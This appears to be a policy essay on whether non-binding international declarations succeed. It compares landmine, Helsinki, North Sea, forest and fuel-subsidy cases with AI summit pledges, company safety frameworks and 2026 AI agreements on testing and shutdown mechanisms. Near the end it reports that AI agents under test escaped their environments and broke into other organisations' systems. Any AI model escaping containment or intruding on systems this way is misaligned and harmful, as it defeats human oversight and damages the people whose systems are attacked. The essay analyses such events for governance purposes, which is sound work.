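The 35 countries outside the treaty include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States (Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists several others). Yet the treaty may have influenced some countries that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States used banned mines only once in more than two decades, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.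 This record could reflect the treaty's influence or the kind of wars the United States was fighting.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, became the first countries to give notice that they were leaving the treaty. It requires six months' notice, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed.

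Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of the mines the parties have destroyed since 1999.

Ukraine cannot withdraw, because the treaty does not allow a country to leave while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced a "suspension" instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension, but Ukraine has continued to produce and use mines. The parties responded more mildly to the five countries that left. Abramson reports that the response expressed "regret", and that New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

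Russia's invasion of Ukraine therefore led some of the treaty's members to give up a binding commitment. The United States, which was limited only by its own policy, relaxed its limits at about the same time. It sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would allow American forces to use them anywhere. The treaty required the five European governments that withdrew to give reasons and wait six months before leaving. It does not seem to have restrained them much beyond that once they believed they might need mines to survive an attack.

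### The Helsinki Final Act: effects that the signatories did not intend

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. They stated that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return, Western governments got promises on human rights, family visits and the work of journalists.

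Soviet leaders apparently expected the human rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act to have no practical effect. But each government had agreed to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations. Similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act in their founding statement.

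Compliance with the human rights provisions was then very poor. Soviet courts sent Orlov to a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests had forced the Moscow group to disband. But the signatories had also agreed to a follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977, which led to others in Madrid and Vienna. Western diplomats used these meetings to ask about prisoners by name. The political scientist Daniel Thomas later argued, in *The Helsinki Effect*, that this pressure helped to end communist rule in Europe. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet Union's other problems, including its economy. The safer conclusion is that the text let dissidents cite commitments their governments had already accepted in public.

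The military provisions developed more steadily. In 1975 the signatories promised 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and allowed each other to send inspectors. They did all this without a treaty, so non-binding agreements can include verification.

The series of meetings became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 members and still has no founding treaty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violated the Final Act's central promise on borders, and the OSCE has since struggled even to agree on its budget. Still, coordination under the Final Act has outlasted the Soviet Union and every government that signed it.

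### The North Sea: an ambitious promise with measured results

In November 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea met in London and promised to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching sensitive parts of the sea by about 50 percent between 1985 and 1995. These nutrients feed algae, which can use up the oxygen in the water when they decay. The ministers made a similar promise about toxic substances carried by rivers and agreed to phase out the burning of waste at sea.

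Two treaties from the 1970s already covered pollution in the area, but the commissions that ran them had made slow progress. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) offers a reason why the ministers could go further. A government that fears breaking a binding rule tends to promise only what it already knows how to deliver. If the promise has no legal force, the government can accept a clear and difficult target without being sure of reaching it.

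By 1995 most countries had met the target for phosphorus and many had met the targets for toxic substances, but nitrogen inputs had fallen by only about a quarter. Phosphorus came largely from detergents and sewage, so governments could reduce it with new washing powders and better treatment plants. Much of the nitrogen came from farms, and farmers resisted cuts.

The nitrogen result shows why the argument for non-binding declarations is attractive. A country that promises a 50 percent cut and achieves 25 percent has done more for the sea than a neighbour that promises 15 percent and keeps its word. In Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, ambitious agreements among students collapsed when some players broke them. The North Sea ministers had an advantage over the students because they met again in 1990 and 1995 and could compare results over many years.

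Binding law also helped them. The European Community adopted directives on sewage and on nitrates from farms in 1991, and in 1992 the governments agreed on a treaty for the north-east Atlantic to replace the older two. Some of the reduction would have happened without the declaration. A fire at a chemical warehouse in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine in 1986, and the countries along the river began their own clean-up before the ministers met in London.

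The North Sea figures only compare pollution inputs before and after the promise. Köppel and Sprinz used a better method, comparing rivers with and without agreements, and found no effect from non-binding ones. They measured a different kind of pollution, mostly in a later period, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Still, the North Sea case is better evidence that governments will make bolder promises when they aren't legally binding than that the promises cleaned the water.

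### Forests and fuel subsidies: promises that fell short

Governments signed two binding treaties at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, on climate and on biological diversity. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Global Environmental Protection in the 21st Century* records that they adopted only non-binding principles for forests. Many rich countries had wanted a forest treaty, but Malaysia, India and others objected to international rules about resources inside their own borders. They also suspected that rich countries, which had cut down much of their own forest, wanted poorer ones to bear the cost.

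Since failing to agree on a forest treaty in Rio, governments have discussed forests in a succession of UN bodies for three decades. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, but there is still no global forest treaty, and the meetings have not brought them much closer to one.

The New York Declaration on Forests of 2014 was far more precise. Dozens of governments, along with companies and campaign groups, set a goal of at least halving the loss of natural forest by 2020 and ending it by 2030. Brazil, which has more rainforest than any other country, did not sign. An independent assessment in 2019, based on satellite images, found that the world had lost tree cover about 43 percent faster since the declaration than from 2001 to 2013. Tree cover includes plantations, and fires accounted for part of the increase, so the figure does not measure deliberate clearing alone, but there was no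 sign that forest loss was being halved.

In Glasgow in 2021, more than 140 countries, this time including Brazil, again promised to halt forest loss by 2030. In 2024, the world lost a record 6.7 million hectares of tropical primary forest, about half of it to fire. Much of the deforestation is to clear land for cattle, soy or palm oil. People who leave the trees standing give up the income from farming that land, and neither declaration created a reliable way to replace it.

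In 2009 G20 leaders agreed to phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies "over the medium term", but defined neither term. Several members, including Britain, then reported that they had no inefficient subsidies to remove. A few pairs of countries, starting with China and the United States, reviewed each other's subsidies, but the reviews were voluntary and carried no consequences.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's subsidies to consumers of fossil fuels were roughly $300 billion in 2009, more than $1 trillion in 2022 and about $600 billion in 2023. These totals are a poor guide to policy because they depend heavily on the oil price. If a country sells petrol for 50 cents a litre when the world price is 60 cents, the subsidy is 10 cents a litre. If the world price then rises to a dollar and the government does not change its policy, the subsidy rises to 50 cents.

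Some G20 members did cut their fuel subsidies. India freed diesel prices in 2014, and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies at the start of 2015. Both governments wanted to save money, and both acted while oil was getting cheaper, when drivers would hardly notice. The G20 promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies was therefore probably not the main reason. When energy prices jumped in 2022, many European governments that had supported the phase-out introduced price caps.

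In 2024 just four countries (Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland) signed a trade treaty with binding rules on fossil-fuel subsidies. None of them is a G20 member in its own right.

### The cases side by side

The table adds ozone, climate and nuclear security to these cases. The number of years to a treaty depends on the starting point. The chemical weapons treaty came 4 years after the Paris conference but about 25 years after the first talks.

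| Case | Key states included | Dated mandate to negotiate | Verification | Cost of compliance | Penalty or reward for outsiders | Standing body | Years to a treaty | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in time | Yes, in 1985 for 1987 | Reports on production and trade | Moderate, then falling | Trade limits; fund for poorer members | Yes | 8 from the 1977 plan | Every country a party; ozone recovering |
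| Climate | Not reliably; United States has left | Yes, in 1995 for 1997 | National reports and reviews | High | None | Yes | 4 from Toronto | Treaties survive; emissions near their peak |
| Nuclear security | Most; Russia left before 2016 | No; treaty text already existed | Mostly governments' own reports | Low for research reactors, high for military stocks | None | IAEA | Amendment in force after 6 | Summits over; some work continues |
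| Chemical weapons, 1989 | Yes | No date | International inspections | High for states with stocks, low for most | Limits on chemical trade | Yes | 4 | 193 parties; declared stocks gone; some violations |
| Landmines, 1996 | No | Yes, for 1997 | Own reports; campaigners' monitor | Low, except for states that fear invasion | None | Small support unit | 1 | 162 parties; five withdrawals |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Yes | No; dated follow-up meeting | Dissidents and reviews; military inspections from 1986 | Higher than Soviet leaders expected | None | Later, the OSCE | None | Meetings continue; principles badly broken |
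| North Sea, 1987 | Yes | No; dated targets | National reports and measurements | Moderate, high for farms | None | Existing commissions | 5 | Treaty body has taken over |
| Forest Principles, 1992 | Yes | No | Very little | Almost nothing required | None | UN forest bodies | None | Talks continue; no treaty |
| New York forest declaration, 2014 | Partly; no Brazil | No; dated targets | Independent satellite tracking | High where forest land is valuable | Little | None | None | 2020 goal missed |
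| Fuel subsidies, 2009 | Yes | No | A few voluntary reviews | High with voters | None | None of its own | 15, among four small states | Promise repeated; no general phase-out |

### Conditions that recur, and cases that contradict them

Among the declarations that achieved something, several conditions come up repeatedly:

- The governments set a next step with a date, whether a treaty, a target or another meeting.
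- Most of them could bear the cost, or the cost fell after they began.
- The states whose conduct mattered most took part, or had a reason to join later.
- Someone could check what had happened and publish it.
- A government or an organisation kept calling people back to the subject.

Of the cases compared, only the ozone and chemical weapons treaties have substantial penalties for outsiders or rewards for joining, and almost every country has joined both. The climate convention attracted almost every country without such incentives, but it sets no binding limits on emissions. Penalties and rewards may therefore matter most when a treaty imposes heavy obligations, though two cases are too few to be sure.

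A negotiating deadline seems to affect how quickly governments agree on a treaty more than whether it succeeds in the long run. Governments met their deadlines in Montreal, Kyoto and Ottawa, but the Kyoto and Ottawa treaties had terms that the United States would not accept, and it never became a party to either. The chemical weapons negotiators had no deadline and took much longer, but their treaty has the most thorough inspections of any in the table.

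Including the important states isn't enough either. They all adopted the Forest Principles, and the G20's members account for most of the world economy. The landmine treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines without the largest armies taking part. One country's restraint on landmines protects civilians even if another country refuses to join. Participation by large states matters more for carbon dioxide, because one large emitter's refusal can cancel out what the others do.

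Verification also doesn't ensure that governments meet a commitment. Researchers could track forest loss by satellite, but governments still missed their forest goal. A standing body can also meet for decades without changing much, as the forest talks have done.

The condition that governments can keep their promises without great sacrifice has the fewest exceptions. The Helsinki Final Act is one, because Soviet leaders accepted, probably by mistake, promises that turned out to harm them. But this condition is also the easiest to misjudge afterwards, because observers tend to conclude that a promise was easy to keep if governments kept it. In 1987 nobody knew that replacing CFCs would prove as manageable as it did. Promises can also become harder to keep. Finland and Poland became parties to the mine ban in 2012, when giving up mines seemed fairly safe, and left after Russia's invasion of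 Ukraine had made it seem dangerous.

Ten cases can't show which of these conditions caused success. Six columns of the table describe possible causes. Even if each could only be present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and the table covers at most ten. A column could also match the outcomes by chance. If someone filled in a column by tossing a coin for each case, it would match the outcomes in at least eight of the ten cases about 5 percent of the time. With six such columns, the chance that at least one matches that well is nearly 30 percent.

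The cases also influenced each other, since climate negotiators copied the ozone treaties. Several of the successes came between 1985 and 1997, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Three cases began after 2000. The promises on fuel subsidies and forests fell short, and the nuclear security summits met only some of their goals. These later efforts may have been designed less well, or almost any design may have worked better in the early 1990s.

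Some of the conditions may be results as well as causes, since governments accept inspectors and deadlines more readily for promises they already mean to keep. A researcher could reduce these problems by drawing declarations at random from old summit records and scoring each one's conditions before looking up its outcome.

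## What governments and companies did with the AI summit pledges

The AI summit texts are recent enough that a reader can note the commitments in each one, and their deadlines, before looking at what happened next. Companies made more promises that an outsider could check than governments, which made very few.

### What each text asked for

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ between countries. The only date in the text is for another meeting, in 2024.

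A smaller group at Bletchley also discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China is not on the list.

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects several more texts that governments adopted in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU wanted an international network for the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The two severe risks they named were that a model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and that it might evade human oversight. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed none of the Seoul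 texts.

The companies' Seoul commitments were more demanding. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, consulting its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

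| Text | Who agreed | What an outsider could check | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Whether governments met again | 2024 |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Whether a network of institutes appeared | No date |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Whether governments proposed risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" |
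| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Whether each published a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Paris AI statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at first | Very little on frontier AI | No date |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Whether several voluntary platforms appeared | No date |

(The Paris count is from Business Standard (2025), and more signatories joined afterwards.)

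The Paris signatories noted the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but added nothing comparable. Britain refused to sign, partly on the grounds that the statement did not adequately address national security, which was nearly the opposite of the American objection to regulation. A year later, the AI Impact Summit declaration did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or frontier AI.

Governments mostly kept their promises about meetings and research. They met in Seoul in 2024, launched the network of AI safety institutes that November, and received the scientific report before the Paris summit, as they had wanted. But they had not agreed by then on risk thresholds, which could have led to limits on what companies built. Climate negotiators had a similar record.

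### Twelve of twenty companies published a framework

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit: Magic, NVIDIA, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve of the twenty companies have published frameworks. All twelve frameworks were already public about a month after the deadline, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the ten days or so before the Paris summit or as it opened, although xAI's was only a draft. The deadline therefore seems to have mattered to these six companies,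 as summit dates did in nuclear security.

The Seoul commitments account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind released its first a few days before the Seoul summit. The first summit, at Bletchley, may have influenced those three. A British minister told the UK Parliament that the government had used the months before Bletchley to encourage leading companies to publish their safety policies.

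*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies failed to publish, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues name six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are neither among the publishers nor among these six, and they bring the total to eight.

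Some of these companies could argue that they had no frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But the promise to publish had no exemption for companies that had fallen behind, and they all signed voluntarily. Nobody penalised them for missing the deadline.

### What the frameworks contain

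A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, so Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and gave a firm commitment a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider".

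Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

The criteria behind these scores go well beyond the Seoul commitments, so the scores do not measure compliance with them, but some of the findings bear directly on what the companies promised. The companies had promised to set thresholds that would let others assess whether a model had crossed them. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, mostly because they used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on another promise, to set out a process for deciding whether to go ahead with a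 model.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They graded documents, so a company's score depends on what it wrote rather than how careful it is. They checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge the quality of that process. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third.

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators go beyond documents and include safety tests, harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

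| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, 2026 index | Overall grade, 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | None published | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None published | D− | D− |
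| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None published | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | None published | F | F |

The index allows a rough comparison of signatories and non-signatories. The top four companies all signed, but three of them had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Further down, Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, have almost identical overall scores (0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4). Mistral signed and finished below both non-signatories. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if signing changed little for companies that were not already interested in safety.

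The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its indicators reflect that. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Its ranking of the leading companies is still fairly close to that of Stelling and colleagues, who used a very different method.

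### A comparison with the White House pledges

American companies had made a similar set of promises to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had kept its promises. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

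Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied by thieves. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted anything undisclosed as a failure, but a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores are therefore minimums, and the true figure for security could be much higher. Apple also had less than six months to produce any evidence, because it signed only in July 2024.

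Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges for much of this uncertainty. The wording was often vague, some promises made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop models, and nobody was required to monitor the results. The Seoul commitments partly avoided these problems, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline.

A paragraph of the Seoul text also covers the same eight subjects as the White House pledges, in the same order, from testing by outsiders to research on the world's greatest challenges, so the American pledges partly survived in an international text. They also outlasted the administration that secured them, at least formally. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

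### Disputes over Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's pause

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. xAI had promised in its draft framework to share such results. The draft also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In the final framework, published in August, xAI removed those thresholds and a promise to let outside experts test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

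Whether Google kept its pledges is more open to interpretation. The company publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for it until about three weeks later, with a fuller account following in late April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI institute, had examined the model.

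The Seoul text does not settle this dispute because companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations without setting a deadline or defining when a model counts as released. A report that appears a month after millions of people have started using a model defeats much of the purpose of testing it first, but the signatories did not rule out such a delay, although they could have done so in one sentence.

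Anthropic made a more fundamental change by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping while others went ahead. That policy did affect the company's conduct. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. In February 2026, it published a new version under which it would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

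Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It replaced its earlier promise with public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The index's expert panel was unconvinced, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore the promise.

Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. Companies may change their approach if they explain why, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning but found no clear justification for the weaker wording that xAI and Google DeepMind introduced. But this permission covers a company's methods for reaching the agreed outcomes, and one of those outcomes is that it will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. The signatories made no exception for a company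 whose competitors are racing ahead. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may revise them. Every signatory can do the same, which is the main weakness of the text.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

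A promise to hold back only if others do is reasonable in the two-state game, provided each side can see what the other is doing. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow down or pause. The institute describes these offers as taking effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

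### The institutes survived, mostly under new names

Britain announced the first AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. The institutes test models and study how to make them safer.

Companies were slow to keep the pledge they made at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeats a report from April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had made the pledge had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. By the end of that year, at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had kept it without a law requiring them to, and the British and American institutes had jointly tested their new models before release.

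Both institutes then continued after a change of government. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept its institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. The new remit focused more on crime and national security and no longer covered bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration kept the work on national security risks and the voluntary testing agreements with companies, and also gave the center the job of opposing foreign rules that it considered burdensome.

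The international network that leaders had proposed in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the EU. They included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which had both endorsed the idea in Seoul. The members have carried out joint tests, partly to find out whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name as both institutes had done.

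The network's membership matters more than its change of name. The United States stayed in after refusing to sign the Paris AI statement, so technical cooperation proved easier to maintain than agreement on a declaration. China has never been a member. The network can improve methods for measuring danger, but it has no authority over what governments or companies do with the results.

The International AI Safety Report has kept its name and original purpose. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, to summarise what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The United States reportedly declined to back the second report.

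Governments still pool tests and evidence, as they agreed to do at Bletchley, even though leaders have turned to other subjects. This coordination is durable but limited. It costs little and doesn't commit anyone to restraining a company, so it has been easier to sustain than the promises on thresholds.

### Which laws took up the content of the summits

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a durable alternative in place. But by then, several governments had legally required safety frameworks or something similar. A law can resemble the Seoul commitments without having come from them, so any claim that they influenced it needs to be checked against the dates.

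| Law | When work began | When it took effect | Closest match to the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce severe risks |
| EU code of practice | Drafting from autumn 2024 | Published in July 2025 | Signatories supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office |
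| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Earlier bills, from 2020 | January 2026 | Developers of very large models manage risks throughout the model's life |
| California's SB 53 | Earlier bill in February 2024 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill in March 2025 | January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework |

The EU AI Act was under way before the summits. The European Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. South Korea's parliament also had a draft in committee by then, though the Seoul summit may have encouraged it to finish the law, which passed in December 2024.

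The EU's code of practice is a better candidate. The Act left the details of the duties for general-purpose models to this code, and drafting began after the Seoul summit. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for companies to show that they are complying with the Act. The code's requirements are much the same as the Seoul commitments: a framework, thresholds, and a decision to go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The code is also linked to the summits through Bengio, who chaired one of its drafting groups while leading the scientific report. Mistral signed the code, and so accepted a legal version of the promise it had not kept after Seoul, but Meta refused to sign.

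California's law is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming binding. Legislators wrote in the statute that AI developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A company that makes a major change to its framework must also publish a justification, much as the Seoul signatories had promised.

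Still, California legislators had been working on the idea before Seoul. A stricter bill introduced in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September, already required a written safety protocol. Both the bill and the Seoul commitments probably drew on the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023. The Seoul commitments then helped spread the practice to more companies, which made it easier for legislators to argue that a legal duty would not be a great burden.

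New York's legislators began work on their bill after the Seoul summit, and their original version went further than California's. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to the Seoul promise not to deploy. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The promise to publish a framework has therefore become much more binding than the promise to stop. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 did not require the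 company to keep such a promise.

The most forceful intervention in the release of a frontier model came under US export controls rather than any of these laws, and it required no international agreement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to a model from OpenAI.

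## Whether the conditions for lasting agreement hold for AI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Governments and companies responded with four agreements between September and November, none of them a treaty. China and 28 other countries had already signed a treaty in July to establish a new AI organisation.

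| Agreement | Who agreed, and when | Notable absentees | What they undertook | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China, 16 July | United States | To set up an intergovernmental body in Shanghai | None reported | None reported |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan | They "call for" testing and standards, and ask UN members to "explore" an institution | None | Left to the proposed institution |
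| US-China channel and dialogue | Both governments, late September | Everyone else | To "establish" a channel for incidents and "exchange views" | Next dialogue in November | None |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, 29 September | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | None reported | The auditors |
| Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies, 9 November | United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta, xAI | They "commit" to common evaluations, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate"; a public repository |

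(Some of these lists stay open, so the counts hold only for the dates given.)

The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started the Call for Control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mostly asks others to act. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a danger threshold. The institution is the most ambitious idea in any of the four agreements, but asking members only to "explore" it is a very weak request.

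The United States and China promised less. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that each side announced an incident channel in its own statement after a summit in Washington. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

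NDTV Profit's report of September 2026 names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies behind the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as the headline of Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) suggests.

The Paris Call, reproduced in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains the firmest promises. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because the summer's incidents happened in testing, before any release. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories are much more cautious about sharing news of incidents, and see value in "exploring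 whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Britain signed the Paris Call, having refused to sign the Paris AI statement in February 2025, partly over national security. The new text names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control, so the change is consistent with the reason Britain gave. But only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control also signed in Paris on 9 November. (Some of the others may simply not have been there.)

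### What Trump and Xi settled in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

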